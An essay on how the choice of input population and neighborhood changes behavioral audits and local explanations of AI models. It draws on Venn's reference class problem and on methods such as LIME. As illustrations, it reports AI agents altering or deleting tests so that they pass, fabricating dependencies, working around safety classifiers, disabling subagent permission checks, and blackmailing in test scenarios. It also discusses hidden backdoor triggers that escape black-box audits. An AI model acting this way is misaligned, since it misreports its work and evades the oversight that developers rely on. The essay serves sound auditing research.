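# How the choice of input population changes behavioral audits and local explanations of AI models

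## Why a claim about a model needs a set of inputs

A behavioral audit judges an AI model by what it does on chosen inputs. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output on a particular input. Auditors use the first to say how often a model misbehaves and the second to say why it misbehaved in one case. Both depend on which inputs the auditors examined and how much weight they gave each one, details they can easily leave out when they state their conclusions. Two auditors who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. Philosophers of probability have argued for a century and a half about a closely related problem, the reference class problem.

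Here, an input is everything the model receives in one run. For a chatbot, that includes the user's message, the operator's instructions that come before it (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation, any attached documents and the results of any tool calls. For a model that scores loan applications, the input is a row of feature values such as income, debts and years in the job. The person running a test often writes only part of the input. *AuditBench* (2026), a suite of language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviors in order to test auditing methods, gives its auditor a tool that takes a user prompt and an optional system prompt and returns the model's response. By default, the tool also supplies a generic system prompt and places anything the auditor adds after it. An auditor who uses this default and reports what a model does "when asked X" is therefore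 reporting what it does when asked X with that generic system prompt in place.

An input population is a set of inputs with a weight on each. For the requests users sent to a model last month, the obvious weight is how often each kind of request came in. For a suite of 200 test scenarios, each scenario usually gets a weight of 1/200, though quite possibly as a default that nobody chose.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of language models before release as typically consisting of prompting the model and observing the response. The paper adds that a small change to the prompt can change the response a great deal, so a rigorous auditor runs many slight variations on the same prompt, but even then the audit covers only the scenarios the auditor can anticipate. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal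 from 2026, uses "audit" more broadly, for third-party checks on whole companies that cover information security and internal decisions about safety and draw on non-public information. A behavioral audit is much narrower and could at most supply some of the evidence for such a check.

Even a local explanation, which concerns one input, needs a population of inputs. Suppose the loan model rejects an applicant with a modest income and large debts, and someone attributes the rejection to the debts. The run itself contains only one row of numbers and one rejection, so the explanation depends on other rows. It could mean that the model would have accepted this applicant with smaller debts, or that it accepts most applicants with ordinary debts. The second claim can be true when the first is false, because this applicant's income may be so low that the model would reject them even with smaller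 debts.

### One man, several death rates

In 1876 the English logician John Venn illustrated the underlying difficulty with an imaginary man, John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Nobody can observe in advance whether Smith will live another year, so people usually ask what proportion of men like him do. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three figures can be correct at once. Venn observed that any individual has indefinitely many properties and therefore belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that inspecting the individual gives no reason to prefer one class to another.

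The reasoning that gets from a proportion to a verdict about Smith has a name, the statistical syllogism, and a simple form:

- A proportion *p* of the members of class *F* have property *G*.
- The individual *i* is a member of *F*.
- Therefore the probability that *i* has *G* is *p*.

*F* is the reference class, the class we assign a single case to in order to give it a probability. Smith's chance of surviving the year is 0.98 if *F* is "men aged thirty" and 0.2 if *F* is "men with cancer". Both arguments have the same form and true premises, but the form doesn't specify which *F* to use. The problem of choosing *F* is called the reference class problem, a name that comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

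This problem does not arise in ordinary deduction. If no man with Smith's cancer lives five years, then Smith will not, and no true statement about residents of India can imply otherwise. A universal statement about a class holds for every smaller class inside it, whereas a proportion need not hold for any of them. Likewise, a model that never does something on a broad set of inputs never does it on any part of that set, but a model that does it on 1 percent of the set may do it every time on some part.

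Smith's cancer obviously matters more than his address, but Venn described a harder case. Suppose that nine in ten English people suffer harm from living in Madeira, and nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it. Smith, now a consumptive Englishman, wants to know whether to go. Both figures could be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen die there or nearly all recover. Venn granted that in practice one would use the figure for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. But that is medical knowledge, which neither figure contains. There are rules for choosing a class, including Venn's own, but none of them follows from the proportions alone. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that versions of this problem affect not only the view that probabilities are frequencies but also its main rivals.

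### The agent that changed a test

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Suppose a developer gives one a function that counts the working days between two dates, a written description of what the function should return, and a file of tests, each of which runs the function on a known case and checks the answer. One test fails because it expects 5 and the function returns 4. The developer writes, "Fix the function. All tests should pass." The agent changes the 5 to a 4 in the test file, leaving the faulty function unchanged, then runs the tests again and reports that they all pass.

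The episode is invented, but agents do behave like this. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". An auditor who reads the log of the working-days task will want to know how often the agent behaves this way, why it did so here, and what it is trying to achieve. The auditor can't answer these questions from the log, because each one concerns runs that are not in it.

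Measuring how often the agent changes tests requires a set of inputs such as all the coding tasks developers give it, each weighted by how frequently it comes up. That set includes tasks on which every test passes at the first attempt, where the agent has little reason to change a test. If an auditor counted only tasks with a failing test, the figure would almost certainly be higher, even though the agent was the same. Both figures are valid, but a company deciding how much of the agent's work to check by hand probably wants the first, while a developer looking at a failing test wants the second.

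To find out why the agent edited this test file, an auditor needs small variations of this one task, such as the same request without the sentence "All tests should pass", with a line forbidding changes to the tests, or with the function renamed. Most other coding tasks are nearly useless here, because how the agent handles a database migration, for example, has little bearing on whether that sentence led it to edit this file. If the agent stops editing the test when the sentence is removed, but still edits it when only the function's name changes, that is some evidence that the sentence was part of the reason. Someone still has to decide which edits to make and how far they may stray from the original.

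A single action can be consistent with different goals. On the working-days task, the agent may have been trying to get the tests to pass by any available route. Or it may have been trying to follow the written description, but misread it, concluded that the test was wrong, and corrected the test in good faith. Running the task again a hundred times, or with the function renamed, might not rule out either explanation. To tell them apart, the auditor needs inputs on which agents with these two goals would act differently.

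Zhong and colleagues build tasks of roughly this kind and call them impossible. They start from an ordinary coding task and change a test so that it contradicts the written specification. In their simplest illustration, the agent must write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but one test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. They instruct the agent to prioritize the specification and leave the tests unchanged. On an ordinary task, an honest solution and a cheat both pass every test, so the pass rate doesn't distinguish them. On an impossible task, the honest solution fails, and any pass means that the agent violated the specification.

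These tasks are contrived, which makes them well suited to the question about goals but poorly suited to the first question. Zhong and colleagues use the pass rate on them to measure propensity, a model's tendency (as opposed to its ability) to behave in a certain way under stated conditions. That rate depends heavily on the conditions. Developers presumably give agents tests that contradict the specification now and then, but a rate measured only on such tasks doesn't estimate how often the agent cheats in a normal week.

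### The average and its population

Claims like these have a common form. Write *x* for an input, *D* for an input population, and *f*(*x*) for whatever the auditor wants to know about the model's behavior on *x*. The claim then concerns

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\, f(x),$$

which is the average of *f* over inputs drawn from *D*. Here *D*(*x*) is the weight on input *x*, and the weights add up to 1. When the question is how often the agent alters tests, *f*(*x*) is the probability that it does so on task *x*. It has to be a probability because language models usually pick their outputs partly at random, so two runs of one task can end differently. For a claim about goals, *f*(*x*) might be the probability that the agent's action on *x* matches what the supposed goal predicts. The explanation of the single case compares two averages, one over edited tasks that keep the sentence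 "All tests should pass" and one over edited tasks that lack it. Claims with "never" in them are not averages, but they need *D* just as much, since they assert that *f*(*x*) is zero for every input in it.

The average can depend heavily on *D* even when the agent, and therefore *f*, stays the same. Suppose the agent alters a test on half of the tasks whose tests contradict the description, and on 1 in 1,000 of all other tasks. If 1 task in 100 has contradictory tests, the average is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6 percent. In a test suite with equal numbers of both kinds of task, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 25 percent.

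The number in "The agent alters tests 0.6 percent of the time" depends on both the agent and *D*, although the sentence has the same form as "the rod is two meters long", which describes the rod alone. Once the sentence includes *D*, only the arithmetic is open to dispute. Problems arise when someone applies the number to a different population or to the one task in front of them. Venn noticed the same problem in insurance. He pointed out that an office could safely insure travelers to Madeira using either the table for the English or the table for consumptives, provided the mix of customers stayed as it was when the office drew up the tables. If the consumptive English noticed which table gave them the cheaper premium and all applied under that one, both tables would be wrong.

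Published audits already contain claims about one model over more than one population. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, rates Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, for overall misaligned behavior on the company's "automated behavioral audit". It also reports that, when the company monitored its internal use of the model, certain evasions, such as working around safety classifiers or launching subordinate agents with permission checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. The audit result describes the model on the audit's scenarios, and the monitoring figure describes it on the work that the company gave it. The two results also count different behaviors, so they need not agree. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce many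 during one task, so a rate per completion can be far lower than the rate per task.

In most audits, the auditor has no access to the target population, which is the set of inputs the conclusion is meant to cover. The tested population is the set the auditor ran. For the coding agent, the target population might be everything developers will ask of it over the coming year, which nobody has yet, while the tested population might be 300 tasks from public code repositories.

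NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice introducing the US standards agency's guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, makes part of this distinction. It separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test set, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one number without specifying which they mean. The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe.

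That correction accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for sampling from the wrong population. The benchmark's makers chose the population of "questions similar to those in the benchmark," and it may not be the one the auditor wants to study. Three hundred short programming puzzles may represent short programming puzzles extremely well but reveal little about repairs to a ten-year-old payroll system. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators state how representative their test items are of the intended task space, and which use contexts or deployment settings the items represent poorly. Evaluators can do this only after deciding what the intended task space is. Before any of the 300 results can count as evidence for or against a conclusion, the auditor of the coding agent has to decide whether that conclusion should cover every task developers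 submit, only those with a failing test, or only those like the working-days function.

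## Does the reference class problem apply to a system that can be queried at will?

Venn thought that a probability is just a proportion within a series of cases, a view philosophers call frequentism. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that replacing frequentism with another account of probability doesn't solve the problem raised by John Smith's several death rates. In his view, each of the main rival accounts has versions that face the same problem, and the versions that avoid it leave it unclear why anyone should act on a probability.

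On the classical interpretation, which goes back to Laplace, the probability of an event is the share of equally possible cases in which it happens. Someone has to decide what the cases are. In a standard example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter, and we know nothing else about them. If equal ranges of length are equally possible, the chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a meter is 1/2. But the faces of such a cube are smaller than a quarter of a square meter, and the largest possible face is one square meter, so if equal ranges of area are equally possible, the chance is 1/4. Using equal ranges of volume gives 1/8.

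The logical interpretation, which Rudolf Carnap worked out in most detail, treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. The support for "Smith will survive the year" changes with the evidence, much as the proportion changed with the class. Propensity theorists such as Karl Popper treat probability as a setup's disposition to produce an outcome at a certain rate when the setup is repeated. For Smith, the setup could be "a man of thirty" or "a man with cancer", and the two have different dispositions.

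Subjectivists take probabilities to be degrees of belief, or credences. The most permissive of them, Bruno de Finetti, required only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of someone who is 99 percent sure that the sun will explode tomorrow and 1 percent sure that it won't. De Finetti's rule permits these credences whatever the evidence. Hájek calls accounts this permissive "no-theory" theories. If credences must also fit the evidence, for instance by matching known frequencies, the reference class problem returns. A patient may belong to a population in which 3 percent have a heart attack within ten years, but she may also smoke, or be an athlete. Calling the 3 percent a credence doesn't show whether her doctor should use it.

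### What is true of Smith, and what to do about him

Hájek separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is that there seems to be one fact about how likely Smith is to survive, but there are too many candidates for it. The epistemological problem is which candidate someone should rely on when forming a belief or making a decision.

Hájek's answer to the metaphysical problem is that probability always involves two things, an outcome and a condition. Textbooks usually start from the plain probability of *A* and define the probability of *A* given *B* from it:

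$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}.$$

Hájek takes conditional probability as basic instead of defining it from unconditional probabilities. An independent reason to do so is that the formula is undefined when *B* has probability zero. A point picked at random from the Earth's surface has zero probability of lying exactly on the equator, yet if it does, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is plainly 1/2. If every probability is conditional, Venn's figures no longer conflict. Smith's chance of survival is 0.98 given that he is thirty and 0.2 given that he has cancer, and there is no unconditional chance of survival that both figures would have to match.

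Smith still needs a single probability to decide whether to put his affairs in order this year. Usually nobody has data on people who match him in every respect, so he can't condition on everything he knows about himself, even though that seems like the right condition. Devanesan describes a patient who takes two drugs whose separate effects are known. The effects might add up, cancel out or do harm together, and without evidence on how they interact, there is no procedure for deriving the figure the patient needs from the two known ones. Hájek concedes that this epistemological problem remains.

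The average $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$ already has the form Hájek recommends because it specifies the input population *D*, so the coding agent's rates of 0.6 and 25 percent don't contradict each other either. This resolves the metaphysical problem for audits, but a company deciding how much of the agent's work to check still has to choose which rate to use.

### The argument for AI models

Applied to models, the argument runs as follows:

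1. An audit makes a claim about a tendency of the model, or about the reason for one of its outputs.
2. Every input the auditor tests belongs to many kinds of input.
3. The model behaves differently on different kinds.
4. Nothing about the model singles out one of these kinds as the right one.

Therefore the audit's claim depends on a choice of kind, and the auditor has to make it.

An input clearly belongs to many kinds at once. The working-days task, for example, is a date calculation, a repair to existing code, a task with a failing test, and a request of only a few words.

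Whether behavior differs between kinds of input is an empirical matter, and the answer depends on how the inputs are grouped. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports 72 runs in which agents had to get a code repository working. Two of the three repositories were impossible to configure correctly, and the third was an ordinary control. In half of the runs the agents were told to make the tests pass, and in the other half only to report whether they passed. The agents fabricated dependencies (outside software that the code needs) in all 48 runs on the impossible repositories and in none of the 24 on the control. Under either instruction, they did so in 24 of 36 runs. An auditor who grouped the runs only by instruction would therefore find the same two-thirds rate in both groups and miss the split between 100 percent on the impossible repositories and 0 percent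 on the control. The rate is two-thirds because two of the three repositories were impossible. With only three repositories, the experiment can't show how far either pattern extends, but it does show that one way of grouping inputs can hide a difference that another reveals.

The premises about what auditors claim and what can be determined from the model are easier to dispute, because an auditor can do things with a model that nobody can do with a person.

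### What rerunning settles

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The class that contains only John Smith has a single outcome, because he lives through the year once, and that outcome is known too late to help predict it. With a model, an auditor can submit the same input a thousand times and count the outcomes, so even a class containing a single input can have as many observations as the auditor's budget allows.

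The number of runs needed is easy to calculate. If *f*(*x*) is the probability that the agent alters a test on input *x*, and the auditor runs *x* independently *m* times, then by Hoeffding's inequality the observed share differs from *f*(*x*) by more than *t* with probability at most

$$2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

An auditor can estimate how often a behavior occurs on one input to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, and 738 runs are enough. Each run must repeat the same conditions, so the auditor has to keep the model version and settings the same and restore any files the agent changed. If a live web search returns something new on the second run, that run has a different input.

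Devanesan makes the same contrast within medicine. A hundred tosses of one die are a good guide to how that die will land, whereas a hundred patients differ in ways that affect their risk. Rerunning a model on one input is like tossing one die repeatedly. The runs differ only in the random draws with which the model picks its words, and the sampling settings fix how likely each draw is, so the auditor does not have to choose how to weight them. The reference class problem therefore does not arise when the auditor asks how often an agent alters the test on exactly this input.

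Auditors seldom want to stop there. The next developer's request will differ from this one by at least a file name, and the auditor's hundreds of runs describe the next request only if the difference doesn't matter. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) illustrates how many responses can come from few inputs. For each behavior it studies, a language model writes one batch of 10 test inputs, the researchers sample 10 responses to each, and they report the fraction of the 100 responses that show the behavior. If an auditor draws *n* inputs independently from a population *D* and runs each one *m* times, the variance of the resulting estimate is

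$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_D(f)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[f(1-f)]}{nm}.$$

More runs per input shrink only the second term. If a model always shows the behavior on half of the inputs in *D* and never on the rest, the second term is zero. With 10 inputs, the standard error is then about 16 percentage points, whether the auditor runs each input ten times or ten thousand times. With 100 inputs run once each, it is 5 points. Both figures assume that the inputs are random draws from the population of interest, which is doubtful when a language model wrote them all in one batch. *Behavioral Couplings* uses the same ten inputs for every training condition it compares, and they suit that comparison better than they would suit estimating how often the behavior occurs in use.

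Claims about a model's reasons also go beyond the one input, though rerunning the model on that input helps test them more than one might expect. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one sample of this reasoning is not enough to support causal claims, since the model could have written many others. The paper proposes keeping the reasoning up to a chosen point and having the model generate the rest again many times. In test scenarios where a model resorts to blackmail, this method showed that sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on the outcome. An auditor who read only one transcript might well have taken such a sentence as the model's motive.

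In resampling, the model generates the alternatives with its own probabilities, so the auditor doesn't have to invent them. But this works only for text that the model writes. The developer wrote "All tests should pass", so resampling the agent's output can't determine what should replace that sentence when the auditor asks whether it made a difference.

An auditor may never think to try some inputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves only on a hidden "trigger set" of inputs, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the tested population. To hit the trigger set at least once with probability $1-\eta$, an auditor who draws inputs at random needs $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ of them, or about 30,000 for a share of 1 in 10,000 and a probability of 95 percent. Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't help in the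 worst case. Srivastava constructs a trigger set scattered so evenly that each new input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of belonging to it, whatever the auditor has already learned. After *m* inputs, the chance of having found a trigger is at most $m\varepsilon$.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a trigger set scattered in that way is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. The minimum error Srivastava derives for this case is smaller than $\varepsilon/4$. The proof that triggers can be common in deployment and still escape an auditor who may submit any input requires someone in deployment to hold secret information, roughly a password. Ordinary failures tend to have a pattern. In Srivastava's example, a self-driving car's makers have hardly tested it in snow, but a customer in a snowy region drives it every day. An auditor with unlimited access to the car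 can test it in snow, but only if the auditor thinks to do so.

### Asking the model, or measuring a trait

The argument also fails if something about the model determines which kind of input is relevant. The easiest way to find out would be to ask the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what language models predict about their own behavior with the rates that evaluations measure. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24), and a model's answers fitted its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behavior. A model's description of itself is therefore mostly a description of AI models in general, which makes it a poor guide to how a particular agent behaves. On evaluations of agents' policies, about 97 percent of the variation that the paper could reliably measure was specific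 to the individual model, compared with 4 percent on capability evaluations, where models largely do badly on the same subjects.

A more ambitious proposal comes from psychological testing. Evaluators normally report a propensity as a rate over some set of prompts. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects that this rate depends on the mix of situations in the test, and proposes measuring an underlying trait instead. If that worked, a claim about a tendency would describe the trait, and the auditor's choice of inputs would affect the precision of the estimate but not the trait's value.

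In their model, each system has a position $\theta$ on a scale such as risk aversion, and each question has a band, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, within which a system is likely to answer well:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharp the edges of the band are, and *A* scales the peak to 1. One of their questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1 percent chance and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so both do badly. A language model assigns the bands using a written rubric, and the researchers then find the $\theta$ that makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

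The estimates respond to real differences. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models system prompts that pushed them toward one end of a scale or the other, the estimated $\theta$ followed the push closely in most cases. But the system prompt is part of the input, so if changing it changes the trait, the trait belongs to the model under a given system prompt, and the auditor still has to choose one. The researchers also tested how much propensities help predict performance in unfamiliar situations. They trained a classifier to predict which exam-style questions a model would get right, first from the abilities each question demands and then with information about propensities added. On benchmarks the classifier had not seen, the added information improved its score by 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was small but statistically significant,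 and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, which they have not yet tested.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since extended the approach to 28 propensities, with over 8,000 questions. Placing a question on the scale is somewhat uncertain. When a second language model rated the questions without seeing their intended bands, it matched both ends of the band exactly for 30.5 percent of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 percent, on a scale with only seven levels. The approach may eventually give auditors a better summary than a raw rate, but for now they still have to say which conditions the summary covers.

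### Can a network learn the right class?

In 2023 the philosopher Oliver Buchholz argued that deep neural networks overcome the reference class problem in some settings. His argument concerns prediction, and one of his examples is the American court case of Charles Shonubi. Officers arrested Shonubi at New York's Kennedy airport in December 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried. The estimate presented to the court drew on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. The reference class could also have been smugglers of every nationality, smugglers at every airport or, in principle, toll collectors, since Shonubi's day job was collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge.

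Buchholz treats the choice of class as a choice of which features to use in a statistical model. Adding features makes the class narrower, which is good, but leaves fewer cases in it. With many features and few cases, a traditional model fits accidental patterns in its data and predicts new cases badly, which is called overfitting. Dropping features avoids this but risks losing some that matter. When hundreds of features are relevant, traditional methods can't produce a class that is both narrow and reliable.

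According to Buchholz, large neural networks can often find a suitable reference class. They take in thousands of features, fit their training data perfectly, and still predict new cases well. Buchholz explains this by two aspects of training. The training algorithm keeps adjusting the network as long as its errors can shrink, so the network should end up using every feature that helps. The algorithm also tends to settle on simple solutions, which give little or no weight to features that don't help. Together these would leave all and only the relevant features, which is close to what the philosopher Wesley Salmon required of a reference class. Buchholz doesn't offer this as a general solution. Training can get stuck before it reaches the smallest possible error, and tiny changes to an input can fool some networks that otherwise predict well.

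An auditor could look for such a grouping inside the audited model, which has certainly learned to treat some inputs alike. But it learned to do so in training for other purposes, such as predicting text or completing tasks, so the groups need not match any question the auditor has. The auditor could instead group inputs by how the model behaves on them, putting every task on which the agent alters tests half the time into one class. Behavior within each class would then be uniform, but the auditor would have to know a task's *f*(*x*) before assigning it to a class, so the grouping couldn't help predict *f*(*x*).

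The other option is to train a second network to predict, from a task, whether the coding agent will alter its tests. This is closer to what Buchholz has in mind, and it could help when running the agent is slow or dangerous. When running the agent is quick and safe, an auditor can run it on the task instead. The predictor also learns from a set of tasks that somebody chose, and the usual reasons for trusting it assume that new tasks come from the same population. If every contradictory test in the training set came from one repository, the network might learn to recognize the repository, and would then fail on contradictory tests elsewhere.

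Even a perfect predictor would neither settle the weights on the tasks nor explain the agent's behavior. Buchholz grants that a network may rely on features that mean nothing to a person, such as single pixels in an image, and accepts that explanation, unlike prediction, requires features people can understand. An auditor who asks why the agent edited the working-days test needs features that someone can name and change, such as the sentence "All tests should pass".

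## Neighborhoods around a single input

An auditor can explain a model's output by changing chosen features of the input and running the model again. The altered inputs form a neighborhood, an input population centered on the original input. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works even when the auditor can't see inside the model.

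Suppose the auditor wants to know why the loan model rejected the applicant with the modest income and the large debts. For tables of numbers, LIME takes five steps:

1. Generate a few thousand altered applicants by drawing new values for income, debts and years in the job.
2. Run the loan model on each of them and record the probability of acceptance.
3. Give each altered applicant a weight, which is larger the more closely they resemble the real one.
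4. Fit a linear function to the recorded probabilities, so that errors on heavily weighted applicants count for more.
5. Read off the coefficients of this function.

The linear function is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates a complex one over a neighborhood. Its coefficients form a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. If debts have the largest negative coefficient, the auditor will report that the debts did most to cause the rejection.

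The weight in the third step is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where *D* is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. An altered applicant at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of 0.37, one at twice that distance gets 0.02, and one at three times that distance gets about 0.0001. LIME's software for tables has a default width, but as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues noted in *S-LIME* (2022), it comes with no explanation. Drawing one kind of applicant twice as often has the same effect on the fit, on average, as doubling its weight. The first and third steps therefore jointly define an input population, and someone who accepts the defaults has chosen one.

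### One definition for eight methods

LIME has many rivals, and they often attribute the same output to different features. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, LIME among them, fit a single definition, which they call local function approximation. Let *f* be the model, $x_0$ the input, and $\mathcal{G}$ the set of simple functions that may serve as surrogates. The explanation is

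$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration of $x_0$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ that defines the neighborhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how much the surrogate differs from the model on the altered input, and its average must be zero exactly when the two agree throughout the neighborhood. The chosen surrogate is the simple function with the smallest average loss.

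All eight methods use linear surrogates, so they differ only in the neighborhood and the loss. Squared error compares the outputs of the model and the surrogate, while gradient matching compares their slopes.

| Method | How it alters the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla Gradients | Adds Gaussian noise whose spread shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
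| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the whole input by a random number just below 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Switches random sets of features off, with weights that fall exponentially | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Switches random sets of features off, with weights that yield Shapley values | Squared error |
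| Occlusion | Singles out one feature at a time, at random | Squared error |

When two of these methods disagree about an output, each may be accurate over its own neighborhood. Practitioners have tended to settle such disagreements by personal preference.

A model with one number as its input is enough to show how far the neighborhood matters. Let $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$, and explain its output at $x = 0$ by the least-squares line over the interval from $-r$ to $r$, with equal weight on every point. The slope of that line is

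$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{r^4/5 - r^2}{r^2/3} = \frac{3r^2}{5} - 3.$$

The slope is −2.4 at $r = 1$, 0 at $r \approx 2.24$, and +2.4 at $r = 3$. Depending on $r$, an auditor would conclude from a correctly calculated slope that *x* lowers the output, has no effect on it, or raises it.

Changing the loss does not always change the explanation. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation *s*, the least-squares slope (C-LIME) and the average gradient (SmoothGrad) are both $3s^2 - 3$. This value is negative when *s* is below 1 and positive when *s* is above 1. As *s* shrinks to zero, it approaches −3, the Vanilla Gradients value.

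Choosing the interval by how well the line fits favors the explanation that covers the fewest inputs, because for a smooth function the fit approaches perfect as the interval shrinks. The fit is still worth reporting. The line accounts for 99 percent of the variation in *f* at $r = 1$, none of it at $r \approx 2.24$, and 51 percent at $r = 3$. These figures expose the middle case, where the slope is zero although *f* ranges from about −4.5 to 4.5. If *x* were something the loan applicant could change, the useful neighborhood would depend on how much they could change it. Moving *x* from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 2, while moving it from 0 to 3 raises the output by 18.

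Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any function in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all possible inputs. However well a surrogate from $\mathcal{G}$ fits its own neighborhood, its loss reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighborhood. This is because, by the definition of $d$, every function in $\mathcal{G}$ has a loss of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ on some input, so its loss reaches that level in any neighborhood containing that input.

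The theorem doesn't restrict where the bad input lies. In the cubic example, the line with slope −2.4 is wrong by 994 at $x = 10$, which may not matter to anyone asking about $x = 0$. For the loan model, the bad input could be an applicant with a negative income. And if the model is itself linear, *d* is zero and the theorem is trivial. So the theorem shows that no linear surrogate of a complicated model is good everywhere, but it takes experiments to find out whether two neighborhoods an auditor might sensibly choose will disagree.

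### Reasonable neighborhoods that disagree

Most of the evidence on tabular data comes from small models and is several years old. Gaudel and colleagues used LIME to explain how a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, classified one wine from its chemical measurements. With a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient in the explanation was zero. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

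The zeros come from how LIME works, not from the wine. LIME generates the altered wines first and weights them afterward. At a width of 0.1, an altered wine at distance 1 gets a weight of $e^{-100}$, so in effect only the original wine counts, and one point can't determine a slope. Gaudel and colleagues propose a variant, S-LIME, that draws the altered inputs from a distribution that narrows along with the width, so some are always close enough to count. On a smooth model, its coefficients approach the gradient as the width shrinks. But a random forest's output is flat between jumps, so a narrow enough neighborhood again yields zeros. For such models, the researchers suggest a larger width or a different kind of surrogate.

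The change in order between 0.75 and 100 is better evidence, because both widths are defensible. A width of 100 gives nearly equal weight to every altered wine, but *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) recommends large widths. The paper also reports that, for a smooth model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width grew, so the choice of width can determine whether a measurement appears to count toward the prediction or against it.

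Garreau and von Luxburg also found that LIME's coefficients can depend on the number of bins used for each feature, a setting that hardly looks like a choice of neighborhood. By default, LIME divides the range of each feature in a table into four bins. Instead of the raw numbers, the surrogate receives a yes or no for each feature, indicating whether the altered value is in the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. When they used five bins instead of four, all the surrogate's coefficients fell to nearly zero.

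For a linear model with true coefficient $\lambda$ on some feature, they show that LIME's coefficient approaches

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{p-1} \sum_{b=1}^{p} (\mu_{*} - \mu_b),$$

where *p* is the number of bins, $\mu_b$ is the average value in bin *b*, and $\mu_*$ is the average in the bin that holds the original value. Take an original value of 1. With four bins the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, the value falls in the third bin, and LIME multiplies $\lambda$ by about 3.3. With five bins the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, the value falls in the middle bin, and the differences cancel. With four bins and an original value of −1, the factor is −3.3, so LIME's coefficient has the opposite sign on the two sides of zero although the model is a straight line.

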